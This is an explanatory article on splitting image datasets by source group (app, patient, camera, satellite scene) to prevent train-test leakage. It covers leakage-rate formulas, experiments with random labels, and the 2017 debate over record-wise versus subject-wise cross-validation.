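# Splitting image datasets by source group to prevent leakage between training and test sets

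## Test sets, random splits and images that share a source

Developers train an image-recognition model on labelled images and test it on others that they held back. The test score estimates how well the model will do on new images. Developers usually split the images at random, but this can make the estimate unreliable when many of the images come from the same source.

Apple built a detector of on-screen controls so that its screen reader, which reads the display aloud to blind users, would work in apps whose developers had left out the descriptions it needs. The detector takes a phone screenshot and outputs a set of boxes, each labeled with a type such as slider, toggle, icon or text field. *Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021) describes its dataset of 77,637 screens from 4,068 iPhone apps, or about nineteen per app.

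Suppose someone randomly assigns four fifths of the app screens to a training set and the rest to a test set. An app with nineteen screens then has about fifteen in the training set and four in the test set. If its designer gave every slider the same thin orange track, that track appears in both sets. A good test score could mean that the detector finds sliders in general, or that it has learnt how sliders look in these apps, and you can't tell which from the score alone. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues divided their screens by app instead of using a simple random split.

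### Training, validation and test sets

Training adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its answers on the training images are mostly right. High accuracy on those images proves little, because a model that only memorized their labels would score perfectly on them and be useless on any others. Researchers therefore hold some images back for testing, a practice that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

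Developers usually hold back two sets, a validation set and a test set, because training leaves some choices open, such as how large the network should be, when to stop training, and how confident the detector must be before a box counts as a detection. Developers make these choices by comparing versions of the model on the validation set. They use the test set only to measure the result once the choices are final. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) insist in *Model validation in machine learning* that a set used to decide when to stop training is still development data, whatever it is called.

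What the test set measures is generalisation: performance on examples from outside the training set, drawn from the population in which the model will work. Let X be an image, Y its correct label, f the trained model and L a loss that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on a new image,

R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))],

which with this loss is just the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute it directly, since that would take every image the model will ever meet. The test set supplies an estimate, the average loss over its n images:

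R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

A test set's estimate of a model's performance depends on how closely the test images resemble the images the model will process in use. If a detector will be used on apps that are not in its training data, its test images should also come from apps that are not in its training data.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small image collection. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the images into k parts, called folds, and trains k models, each on all the folds but one. The developer then tests each model on the fold left out of its training. With five folds, each image is used four times for training and once for testing, and the developer reports the average of the five scores. Some developers use cross-validation in place of a validation set and still keep a separate test set, while others, with little data, use it as the test itself.

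Cross-validation with images assigned to folds at random repeats a random split k times, with the same weakness each time. Baygin and colleagues warn that repetition may produce scores that agree closely but are all too high, because related images fall on both sides of every split. Averaging the scores removes the luck of a particular split, but the model is still tested on familiar apps rather than new ones.

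### The assumption behind a random split

A random split relies on the assumption that the images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that all the images come from one process, with the same chances of producing each kind of image. "Independent" means that knowing one image doesn't help predict the next, beyond what is already known about the whole population. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, notes that this assumption is common in theory but rarely holds in practice.

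A random split would be right if each screenshot came from an app picked independently from a very large pool. The test screens would then be no more closely related to the training screens than future screens will be, and any random sample could represent future screens as well as any other.

The images in a collection are rarely sampled independently. People choose an app and then capture many of its screens, or a hospital scans a patient and stores a whole stack of images. Chance mostly affects which apps or patients enter the collection, and each one then contributes a group of related images. Shuffling the images afterwards does not make them independent, because it changes only the order of the files and leaves two screens from the same app just as similar.

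### Source groups and two ways to split

A source group consists of all the images that share an origin, such as an app, website, patient, camera or scene, and therefore resemble each other more than images from different origins do. An image-wise split randomly assigns each image to the training, validation or test set, regardless of its source. A group-wise split assigns all the images in a source group to the same set.

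The same rule applies to the validation set. If the test apps are new but the validation screens come from the training apps, the test score is still a fair measure of the final detector. But the developer chose among versions by their performance on familiar apps, and may have picked one that relies on features particular to those apps.

The source group is the app for the screenshots in the opening case, and is commonly the patient for medical scans. An MRI scan of the head produces a series of cross-sections, called slices, and researchers often treat each slice as a separate image. One widely used collection of brain-tumour scans holds 3,064 slices. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) report that these come from only 233 patients, or about thirteen slices per patient. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*,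 Li and Oluwadare (2026) note that slices from one patient in this collection can share anatomy, tumour shape and scanner settings. An image-wise split divides a patient's slices between the training and test sets, whereas a group-wise split keeps them together.

Camera traps are motion-triggered cameras that ecologists strap to trees, and their images can share a source at two levels, the burst and the camera. A single passing badger sets off a burst of nearly identical frames within seconds. The camera also stays in place and, according to Fergus (2026) in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, photographs the same background for months or years. Frames from one burst share the animal, the light and the background, while frames taken a season apart by the same camera may share only the background, which a model can still learn. Fergus grouped British camera-trap images and assigned each whole group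 to a single set.

A satellite scene is too large for most networks, so researchers cut it into small square patches, which form a group because they share a source. Neighbouring patches can show two ends of one housing estate under the same sun. *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (2026), which cuts its scenes into a grid of tiles 128 metres across, notes that tiles from one scene are not independent samples. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, Kashyap and Wasu (2026) split 2,048 patches from 128 scenes, sixteen to a scene, both image-wise and group-wise. For the image-wise split they drew 30% of the patches at random for testing, which takes about five patches from a typical scene and leaves the other eleven in training. For the group-wise split they held out 39 whole scenes, with all 624 of their patches.

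### Leakage, and which kind this is

Leakage is information that a model gets in training but would not have in the use the test is meant to represent. With an image-wise split, this information comes from related images. The training screens show the model what the test apps look like, but the finished detector will have no such preview of an app released next year. Baygin and colleagues tie leakage to the intended use rather than listing information that is always forbidden, so an overlap that invalidates a claim about new apps may be harmless to a claim about the apps already in the collection.

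Their guide sorts leakage into eight kinds, each with a sign that should make a developer suspicious.

| Kind of leakage | How the information crosses | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Subject or group | Related records of one subject are in both sets | Scores from a split by record far exceed scores from a split by subject |
| Site or device | The model exploits traits of a hospital or scanner that go with the labels | Good scores on mixed centres, poor ones on a centre left out of training |
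| Duplicate or augmentation | Copies or altered versions of one original are in both sets | Near-perfect matches between test and training images |
| Normalisation and imputation | Averages or rules for filling gaps come from all the data | The score drops when they come from the training data alone |
| Feature selection | Test labels help to decide which measurements the model uses | The model predicts random labels better than chance |
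| Test-set erosion | Test scores guide later decisions | The test score climbs from version to version with no independent gain |
| Temporal | Later data inform predictions about earlier moments | The score collapses when the split follows the calendar |
| Label | An input contains the answer or a proxy for it | One or a few inputs give an implausibly high score |

The first two rows both describe source groups, with the patient as the source in one and the hospital or scanner in the other. Several of the remaining kinds are often mistaken for group leakage, so a developer who has fixed one of them may believe that group leakage is fixed too.

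An image collection with no duplicates can still contain many images from the same source. Two neighbouring slices of one tumour are different files with different pixels, and Vangala and colleagues point out that no duplicate detector flags them, even though they provide nearly identical evidence. Li and Oluwadare computed a hash, a short code derived from the pixel values, for each of the 3,064 brain slices and found no two images alike. When they divided the slices into five folds without grouping them by patient, 224 of the 233 patients had slices in more than one fold.

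Exact copies and siblings also need different remedies. A developer can delete an exact copy because it adds nothing, but a sibling slice is good data that only needs to be on the same side of the split as the other slices from its source. In between are near-duplicates, images that differ only slightly, for example through resizing, compression, a watermark or a moment's delay. The frames of a camera-trap burst are both near-duplicates and siblings, but a near-duplicate search that finds the burst will miss a frame that the same camera took in another season.

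Tuning on the test set is a different fault from group leakage, and it can occur even when every test image is unrelated to every training image. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best test score has chosen partly for luck. Baygin and colleagues count this as leakage. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) disagree in *Don't Push the Button!*. In their view, no knowledge passes from the test data into training, and the evaluation is biased because of the multiple comparisons problem, in which the best of many tries looks better than it is. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since choosing the settings is part of making the model. The distinction still matters in practice because a fresh test set corrects for tuning but not for group leakage if it consists of more screens from the same apps. Group leakage also distorts the results even when a test set is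 used only once.

Preprocessing can also cause leakage. Many developers rescale their images before training, for instance by dividing every pixel value by an average. According to scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, that average should come from the training images alone, because an average over all the data lets the test images influence the model. Splitting the data before calculating the average prevents this. Some calculations avoid the problem because they use only one image at a time. Li and Oluwadare, for example, scaled each slice by its own darkest and brightest values, so no slice affected another.

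A developer can compute every average from the training set alone and still split images that share a source, with fifteen screens of an app in one set and four in the other. A dataset can also have both problems at once. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, researchers normalise all their retinal scans together and then split them by eye. If a patient's left eye is in the test set and the right eye is in the training set, the left-eye scan has contributed to the average used to normalise the training data, and the model has also trained on a scan from the same patient.

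The guide adds a few checks for doubtful cases but says none is conclusive alone. A high score is a reason to look for a leak, but it isn't evidence of one. The most direct check for group leakage is to repeat the evaluation at the level the claim is about, by patient instead of by image, and see whether the score falls. Another is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole analysis, which should bring the score down to chance.

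With grouped images, the result of the second check depends on how the labels are shuffled. Each patient in the brain-tumour collection has a single type of tumour. If every slice gets its own random label, slices from the same patient no longer reliably share a label, so recognising the patient no longer helps and the score falls to chance even though the leak remains. The shuffle has to give all thirteen slices from a patient the same random label. A model that recognises patients will then beat chance under an image-wise split, even though the labels are unrelated to the tumours.

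## Why a random split over images overstates generalisation

The argument against an image-wise split has three premises:

1. Images from one source are more alike than images from different sources.
2. An image-wise split puts images from most sources on both sides, some in the training set and some in the test set.
3. A model can use this likeness to get test images right.

If all three hold, the test score mostly reflects the model's performance on sources in the training set, and it usually overestimates performance on new ones.

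Any of the premises can fail. Some images share a source without looking alike. A stock-photo website carries the work of thousands of photographers, and training on some of its pictures helps a model little with the others. If nearly every source has contributed only one image, a random split has almost no groups to divide. The likeness between images may also be useless for the task. A shop's watermark won't help a model tell a fan from a power supply if the shop sells both in the usual proportions. Finally, if a developer only tests an off-the-shelf recogniser on the collection, the recogniser gains nothing from related images in the training set because it never trains on them.

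Screens from the same app look visibly alike. We can calculate how often a random split puts images from one source in both the training and test sets, but we need experiments to find out whether models exploit this.

### How often a test image has a sibling in training

Suppose each image goes to the test set independently with probability t, and otherwise to the training set. A test image from a source with n images has n − 1 siblings. Each sibling also lands in the test set with probability t, so all of them do with probability t^(n−1). In every other case at least one sibling is in the training set, which has probability

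1 − t^(n−1).

With a fifth of the images in the test set (t = 0.2), the results are as follows.

| Images per source (n) | Chance that a test image has a sibling in training | Average number of siblings in training | Chance that the source is on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.9984 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.99999999999995 | 15.2 | 0.99 |

For an app with twenty screens, the chance that a test screen has no sibling in training is about one in 19 trillion.

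Pairs are common in eye research, where a dataset often contains one photograph of each eye. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) addresses the leakage that occurs when a random split separates a patient's two eyes. With a test fraction of t = 0.2, this happens to only 32% of patients, yet 80% of test images have their partner in the training set. The figures differ because most of the other patients have both eyes in the training set and contribute no test images. The percentage of patients split between the two sets therefore understates the share of test images affected.

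The formula is slightly simplified because splitting software usually draws a fixed number of test images, so the draws aren't strictly independent. In a large collection this makes almost no difference. If some images go to a validation set, a test image's siblings can end up there too, and the probability that at least one is in training becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1), where p is the share of images in training and n is the number of images per source. With p = 0.7 and five images per source, this is still above 99%.

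The brain-tumour slices, about thirteen per patient, allow the formula to be checked against real data. Two public collections reuse them, and Vangala and colleagues traced some of the test images back to the original patients. In one collection, 192 of the 201 traceable test images (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set. In the other collection, every traceable test image did. The formula predicts almost 100% for thirteen slices per patient, and the first collection's figure may be lower because some patients have only one or two slices in it.

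### The leakage rate

Sources vary in size, so a single value of n can't describe a whole collection. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, define a leakage rate that covers any mixture of sizes. Their collection consists of photographs of data-centre hardware, such as hard drives and network cards, for sorting machines that decide what can be resold. Every image x belongs to one group, g(x). Let T be the training set, S the test set, and G_T = {g(y) : y ∈ T} the set of groups with at least one image in training. The leakage rate is the share of test images whose group is among them:

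L(T, S) = |{x ∈ S : g(x) ∈ G_T}| / |S|.

A group-wise split has L = 0 by construction. For a random split over images, Lobandi and colleagues give a rate of 0.75.

L is lower here than the probabilities above because 70% of the groups in this collection consist of a single image, which can't have a sibling. L can still be high because it counts images, and a large group supplies more of them than a small one. For example, a collection with 700 groups of one image and 300 groups of seven has 2,800 images, of which 2,100 have siblings. With t = 0.2, nearly every one of those 2,100 that lands in the test set has a sibling in training, so L is about 0.75 even though 70% of the groups can't leak.

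L also depends on how the developer defines a group. Lobandi and colleagues group near-duplicates, so their split has L = 0 under that definition, but it may still put one photograph from a web page in the training set and a different one from the same page in the test set. For the brain-tumour slices, an image-wise split has L = 0 if a group is a set of identical files, but L close to 1 if a group is a patient.

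### What the reported score is made of

Let K be the known-source accuracy, meaning accuracy on new images from sources that were in the training set, and N the new-source accuracy, meaning accuracy on images from sources that were not. A share L of the test images comes from known sources, and the model gets a fraction K of those right. It gets a fraction N right among the remaining 1 − L. The accuracy over the whole test set is therefore

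reported score = L·K + (1 − L)·N.

Suppose a model scores 0.95 on images from sources it saw in training and 0.70 on images from new sources. If a random split leaves 75% of test images sharing a source with the training set, the reported score is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.89. With five images per source, that share rises to 99.84% and the reported score to 0.9496, almost the same as the score on familiar sources. A group-wise split would give 0.70, because every test image would come from a new source.

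If the developer presents the score as accuracy on new sources, the inflation, or the excess over the true figure, is

L·K + (1 − L)·N − N = L·(K − N).

At L = 0.75 that is about 19 percentage points. The inflation disappears if no source has images in both the training and test sets, because L is then 0. It also disappears if the images of a source aren't alike, or the model can't use their likeness, because K then equals N.

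Scoring only the test images that have no sibling in training is not a reliable way to correct for leakage in a random split. With five images per source, a test set of 1,000 images would contain only one or two of them. A collection with many single-image groups would supply plenty, but they may be easier or harder than the others for reasons unrelated to leakage. Lobandi and colleagues kept every near-duplicate of a test image out of training, and their classifier still got 67.3% right on the test images that had a near-duplicate somewhere in the collection, against 62.6% on those that had none. Under a leaky split, someone comparing these two sets of images could easily have attributed the whole difference to the duplicates.

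The formula treats K and N as fixed, but both can vary. K is likely to be higher when a test screen has fifteen siblings in training than when it has one. N depends on how many sources the model trains on, which changes with the split. An image-wise split gives the model a few images from nearly every source, while a group-wise split gives it all the images from fewer sources. The model from the image-wise split might be somewhat better on new sources, but its test set contains too few new sources to show this.

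Li and Oluwadare therefore caution that the difference between their image-level and patient-level scores isn't purely an effect of patient identity. The fellow-eye audit partly addressed this problem by scoring both models on the same two sets of test images, one from patients whose other eye was in the training set under the random split and one from wholly unseen patients. Differences in test images therefore can't explain a gap between the two models' scores on either set, though the training sets still differ.

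### Three ways to exploit a known source

K can exceed N for several reasons, and they don't all apply to every task.

The crudest shortcut is recalling a near-duplicate. If one frame from a burst of badger photos is in the training set and the next is in the test set, a model that has memorised the first can repeat its label, and a detector can also repeat the position of its box. This works for almost any task, but only if the training set contains nearly the same picture. The recalled label may also be wrong. Lobandi and colleagues found that putting near-duplicates back into training raised accuracy by 3.0 points when an AI model had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 when people had. The gain was larger with machine-made labels because a memorised duplicate reproduces its group's label whether or not it is correct.

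A model can also predict the label from a source fingerprint, meaning visual traits that identify a source, such as scanner noise or a background. This can happen without any nearly identical images, as long as every image from the source has the same label. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examines an extreme case, a collection of chest X-rays with accompanying health records. For each of the 6,074 patients with several X-rays, none of the eight diagnostic labels changes between X-rays, even when they were taken years apart and pneumonia would have cleared up. A model that recognises the patient can therefore score better than one that correctly reads the lungs.

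In that collection, a patient can be identified even without the image. The model also receives eleven values from the patient's health record, and these are the same for all of a patient's X-rays. Only 152 combinations of values belong to more than one patient, so the record identifies nearly everyone else.

Measurements of people can often identify the person measured. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* trained classifiers on recordings of children's movements to predict which child had made each movement, and the classifiers were right every time. Differences between people can also persist for months. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, analysed brain-wave recordings of fifteen people over 199 days and found that differences between people accounted for far more of the variation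 than differences between sessions. Putting a person's January recordings in the training set and their July recordings in the test set would not have removed the leakage.

App screenshots are different because labels vary within a source. One screen may contain text, icons and three toggles, so the detector can't label them just by recognising the app. It can still benefit from familiarity with the app's style, such as the orange slider track, which is a valid cue but of little use in other apps. This familiarity probably matters most for rare controls. Zhang and colleagues had 741,285 labelled pieces of text but only 1,808 sliders, about one for every 43 screens, so a training screen from the same app may contain one of the few sliders that resemble the one in the test set.

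Camera traps, which photograph different animals against a fixed background, provide older evidence of the same effect. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) found that the best algorithms of the time did very well on images from the locations they were trained on and poorly on images from new ones, especially when classifying whole images.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents, AI systems that operate a phone by tapping and typing. The agents were given identical tasks, such as setting an alarm, in the apps of an established benchmark and in new apps with the same function. They succeeded 38.7% of the time in the benchmark's apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Giving them a list of the steps didn't close the gap, because the list didn't show where the buttons were in an unfamiliar app. The study didn't compare ways of splitting a dataset, and some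 of the new apps may be harder to use, although a person could complete every task in them. Still, the result shows how much performance can depend on an app's design when the task stays the same.

In many tasks, an image's source partly predicts its label. For example, a camera beside a badger sett photographs mostly badgers. A model that recognises the background and always answers "badger" will be right on most of that camera's images without having learnt what a badger looks like.

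| Task | Recall of a near-duplicate | Label from a source fingerprint | Familiar style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour type in brain slices | Yes, between neighbouring slices | Yes, each patient has one type | Anatomy, scanner settings |
| Controls in app screenshots | Only if someone captured nearly the same screen twice | Hardly, one screen has many kinds of control | Colours, icons, shapes of controls |
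| Species in camera-trap images | Yes, within a burst | Partly, if one species dominates at a camera | Background, viewing angle |
| Disease in photographs of both eyes | Unlikely, the two eyes differ | Partly, if both eyes have the same disease | Camera settings, traits common to both eyes |

### An experiment with meaningless labels

With real labels, it is hard to tell how much of a model's score comes from recognising the source, because the model may also pick up real signs of disease. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, avoided this problem by using random labels. They took brain scans of 200 people, half of them healthy and half with Alzheimer's disease, and from each person kept the eight slices with the most varied grey levels. They then labelled each person "patient" or "healthy" at random, regardless of diagnosis, and gave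 all eight of that person's slices the same label.

They trained three networks on these labels, once with the slices assigned to folds at random and once with each person's slices kept together.

| Network | Test accuracy, split by slice | Test accuracy, split by person | Training accuracy, split by slice | Training accuracy, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, last layers retrained | 95.9% | 53.4% | 100% | 63.4% |
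| VGG16, all layers retrained | 94.8% | 49.3% | 100% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 50.8% | 99.1% | 84.5% |

With labels that carried no information about the brain, a random split over images produced accuracy of up to 96%, while a split by source group produced about 50%, which is chance level.

Suppose a healthy woman happened to get the label "patient". When one of her slices is in the test set, about six of the other seven are in training. Yagis and colleagues give the number of folds as five in one place and ten in another, but even with five, the chance that all seven are missing from training is one in 78,125. Training adjusts the network until it outputs "patient" for those six slices. No signs of disease go with the label, so the network has to rely on features that set her apart from the other people in the training set, perhaps the outline of her brain or the size of its fluid-filled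 cavities. Her test slice has the same features, so the network outputs "patient" again, which counts as correct because the test slice has the same made-up label. The network can do this without identifying her, because it only has to give similar outputs for similar images.

When all of a subject's slices are in the test set, the network has not been trained on any images of that person's brain. Its prediction depends on which training subjects the person resembles, and since everyone's labels were random, it will be right about half the time.

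In the formula, N is 0.5 by design and L is practically 1, so the reported score is effectively K, and anything above 50% is inflation. Yagis and colleagues also found inflated scores with the true diagnoses, but in that case nobody knows N in advance.

Under the split by person, the networks didn't fit even their training labels very well. Yagis and colleagues chose the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the network is, by accuracy on validation folds inside the training data. If they split those folds in the same way as the test folds, validation by slice would have favoured learning rates that let the networks memorise people, while validation by person would have given no learning rate a real advantage. That would explain the difference in training accuracy, and it would mean that the leak influenced the choice of model as well as its score.

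The networks may have recognised people or merely recalled near-duplicates, since neighbouring slices from one scan can look almost the same, and the experiment can't separate the two. Evidence from outside imaging suggests that recognising people can be enough to produce a high score on a random split. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used smartphone voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, who had each contributed at least 100. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, keeping one diagnosis per person, and split the recordings at random. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient's recording above a healthy person's, which is 0.5 for guessing. Over 1,000 shuffles the AUC centred on 0.95.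 It was no better with the true diagnoses, so the classifier had apparently learnt to tell 22 voices apart and little or nothing about Parkinson's disease.

When they repeated the test with 42 and then 240 participants, the AUC for shuffled diagnoses fell, because 240 voices are harder to tell apart than 22. A large number of sources can therefore bring K closer to N even when L stays near 1.

Some researchers still defend random splits for such data. They argue that people vary so much that a model trained on only some of them misses part of the pattern, and that this lowers its score on a split by person. Chaibub Neto and colleagues accept that their own classifiers had this problem and recommend collecting data from more people. Poorer training may well account for part of the gap in studies with real diagnoses. It can't explain the results with random labels, because no amount of extra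 training data would help a model predict a random label for a person it has never seen. Yet the networks that Yagis and colleagues tested on random slices with such labels were right about 95% of the time.

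## New images or new sources: what the score is meant to estimate

The 95% that networks scored on meaningless labels was a correct estimate of how they would do on new slices from the same 200 people, because each new slice would have carried the same made-up label as that person's other slices. The score was wrong only as an estimate for people outside the study, so whether a score is inflated depends on what it is meant to estimate.

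Apple's screen reader has to find the sliders in whatever app its user opens, including apps that didn't exist when Apple trained its control detector, so Apple mostly needs the new-source accuracy N. A bank might instead train the same kind of detector on screenshots of its own app and run it after every update to check that no button has disappeared. The bank needs the known-source accuracy K, because its detector will only ever run on that app. A test on unfamiliar apps would understate how well the detector works, since it will always have the advantage of being trained on the bank's own slider.

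An image-wise split isn't quite right for the bank either. If the same settings screen appears in Monday's and Tuesday's versions of the app, a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. The bank cares about next month's screens, so it should train on older versions and test on later ones.

### Copying the relation between training data and use

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, state the general principle: the test set should stand in the same relation to the training set as the data that the model will meet in use. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, turned this into a theorem. Write P(A, B) for the joint distribution of two sets of data, which covers both how each set varies and how the two are related. If

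P(training folds, held-out fold) = P(training data, data in use),

then cross-validation is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated samples its average equals the true average error in use. The proof is short. The same calculation turns either pair of datasets into an error, so if the pairs have the same distribution, the errors have the same average. Rabinowicz and Rosset worked with squared error. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, showed that the condition is sufficient for any loss, including the right-or-wrong loss used for image labels.

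The condition doesn't require the images to be independent of each other. Rabinowicz and Rosset complain that researchers often avoid ordinary cross-validation for correlated data because they wrongly believe it is always biased. In their simplest example, measurement j from group i is

y_ij = (a part predictable from the inputs) + b_i + ε_ij,

where b_i is an offset common to the whole group, with variance σ_b², and ε_ij is noise, with variance σ_ε². Given plenty of data from a group, a model can learn its offset, and the mean squared error on new measurements from that group is then about σ_ε². The offset of a new group is unknown, so the error there is about σ_b² + σ_ε². Cross-validation with random folds gives about σ_ε² in both cases, which is right for the known groups and too low for new ones.

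Many uses lie between the bank's and the extreme case of nothing but new apps. Let q be the share of images in use that come from sources in the training set. The accuracy in use is then q·K + (1 − q)·N. A test set with leakage rate L gives L·K + (1 − L)·N, so the reported score is off by

(L − q)·(K − N).

The score matches the accuracy in use when L equals q. Take the earlier values, K = 0.95 and N = 0.70, and suppose that 40% of the screens a blind user opens belong to apps in the training set. The accuracy in use is then 0.80. An image-wise split would report about 0.95, which is too high, and a group-wise split would report 0.70, which is too low. Apple could mix test images from known and new apps to match q, but q varies between users, and someone who relies on an app outside the training set gets an accuracy of N. Reporting K and N separately is therefore more useful.

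### The dispute of 2017

Saeb and colleagues write about data from sensors, such as phones that record how a patient walks. They compare "record-wise" splits, which assign each short recording at random, with "subject-wise" splits, which keep each person's recordings together. These correspond to image-wise and group-wise splits, with each person as a source.

Saeb and colleagues argue for splitting by subject because a diagnostic tool is for new patients, of whom it has no labelled recordings, so recognising people won't help it. They give an example with four imaginary people. The two healthy ones walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a subject-wise test gives an accuracy of about 50%. But if each person contributes ten recordings and the split is record-wise, the same person's recordings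 can be in both the training and test sets. Each person walks at a different speed, so the model can label every recording correctly by matching speeds.

They then tested real data from 30 people who carried a phone during six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. The model had to identify the activity in each of 10,299 windows of 2.56 seconds. With record-wise folds the error was about 2%, however many people or folds they used. With subject-wise folds it was 27% with two people, where the model trained on one and was tested on the other, and fell to about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. This experiment is closer to app screenshots than diagnosis is, because everyone performed all six activities, so recognising the person does not reveal the label. Even so, the record-wise folds greatly underestimated the error on new people.

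A simulation let them compare both estimates with the truth. They generated the value of feature n in record r of subject s as

y = a·β_s + b·u_sn + c·v_srn + d·ε_n,

where β_s is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u varies from person to person, v varies between one person's records, and ε is a term common to everyone. They fixed the disease effect at a = 0.5 and varied b and c from 0 to 2, with 4 to 32 people and 100 records from each. To find the true error, they ran the trained classifiers on ten further simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to it, while the record-wise estimate was much too low. With few subjects, increasing the differences between people (b) raised the subject-wise error sharply and left the record-wise error unchanged, since the classifier had already met nearly everyone in training.

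Finally, they reviewed 62 published studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction. Of these, 28 split by record and 34 by subject. Among the 47 that gave a usable accuracy, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise studies and 13.0% for subject-wise ones. The studies covered different diseases and devices, so the split may not explain the whole difference. The controlled comparisons are better evidence of the split's effect, and the review mainly shows how common record-wise splitting was.

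*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains the argument that followed. Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who had both reviewed the Saeb group's paper, each wrote a part, and the group replied at the end.

Little objected that data can cluster by person and still be independent. Suppose each recording is drawn by picking a person at random and then picking one of that person's possible recordings at random, which statisticians call a mixture model. Every draw has the same distribution and none affects another, so a random split yields two independent sets with the same distribution, as standard theory requires. A subject-wise split puts different people in each set, so the two sets have different distributions. Little showed this mismatch for a feature of real speech recordings, where every person's values differed significantly from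 everyone else's. Each person's successive recordings were almost uncorrelated (the average correlation was 0.06), which Little took as evidence that they were effectively independent.

As mentioned earlier, Little also defended random splits on the grounds that models trained on only some of the people underfit, or miss part of the pattern, which could explain the higher errors that Saeb and colleagues found. He further concluded that a subject-wise split leaves the underlying confound in place. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age, and a subject-wise split won't expose it. He advised researchers to try both splits and treat a large discrepancy as a sign of a confound, which they should then remove from the data.

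Varoquaux argues that the scientific or clinical question should determine how the data are split. A test of diagnosis has to use new people. A device that tracks the course of one patient's illness may adapt to that patient, so its test should hold out later measurements of the same people. In the notation of his reply, the outcome y depends on the data X and on another variable Z, such as the subject's identity. The expected error for new subjects is an average over Z, so each subject's data should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For known subjects, the expected error is conditional on Z, and each subject should appear in both sets.

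Saeb's group replied that a subject-wise split obviously mimics the diagnosis of new patients. If a study recruits at random from the target population, the people left out for testing are no different from people who never took part. They conceded that even this test can be too lenient, since developers may tune their models on the test subjects by using them repeatedly. They also agreed that some tasks require past data from the same patient, but a record-wise split doesn't suit those either, because it lets a model use a patient's later data to predict earlier data. They still rejected record-wise splits for diagnosis, arguing that with a small enough group, such a test could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of the nose.

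Little's mixture argument is sound for new recordings of the same people, but it fails for diagnosis. If each recording came from a person picked at random from a population of a million, 2,200 recordings would contain only two or three pairs from the same person. The voice study described earlier had 22 people with at least 100 recordings each, which random sampling of this kind would not produce. The serial correlation of 0.06 doesn't support the argument either. In the model with group offsets, successive values from one person vary independently around that person's offset, so their serial correlation is zero. But across the population, any two values from the same person have a correlation of σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_ε²), because they share an offset. The mismatch that troubled Little is also part of what a diagnostic test should measure, since the next patient will differ from the training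 patients in the same way.

Underfitting is a better objection, though Chaibub Neto and colleagues concluded that underfitting alone couldn't explain the gap. Little was also right that a subject-wise split doesn't control for a confound like age.

The terms "diagnosis" and "prognosis" don't determine which split to use. In their tutorial *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) suggest record-wise splits for diagnosis at a clinical visit and subject-wise splits for prognosis over time, the reverse of what Saeb and colleagues recommend. A developer can avoid the confusion by asking whether the model will have trained on earlier, labelled data from the patient it is assessing.

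### Do the premises hold for images?

A group-wise split makes sense only if the model will be used on new sources. A wildlife reserve with fixed camera traps may need a model only for the cameras it already has. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, built a species classifier for Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. They split the images by trigger event, which kept each burst together but put images from the same camera in both the training and validation sets. On the validation images, 90.2% of the classifier's confident answers were correct. They then ran it on 623,333 later images from the same sites. Two experts checked a random sample of 1,000 confident answers and found 88.6% correct. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about two percentage points, so the validation score was a good estimate of accuracy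 on the later images. It would have been a poor estimate of accuracy in another park, because earlier classifiers did badly at new locations.

A group-wise split also assumes that the sources in the collection represent those the model will be used on. Saeb and colleagues make this explicit when they require random recruitment. Image collections seldom meet that standard. If a developer collects only popular, well-designed apps, the held-out apps will be popular and well designed too, and the score may be too high for an app like a small town's bus timetable. Little's example of age has an equivalent in medical imaging. Suppose every scan with a tumour comes from one hospital and every healthy scan from another. A classifier can then separate them by scanner noise, and splitting by patient does not prevent this, because the noise differs in the same way for new patients from those two hospitals.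 Varoquaux describes a study of brain scans that held out whole imaging sites to test whether its results carried over from one site to another.

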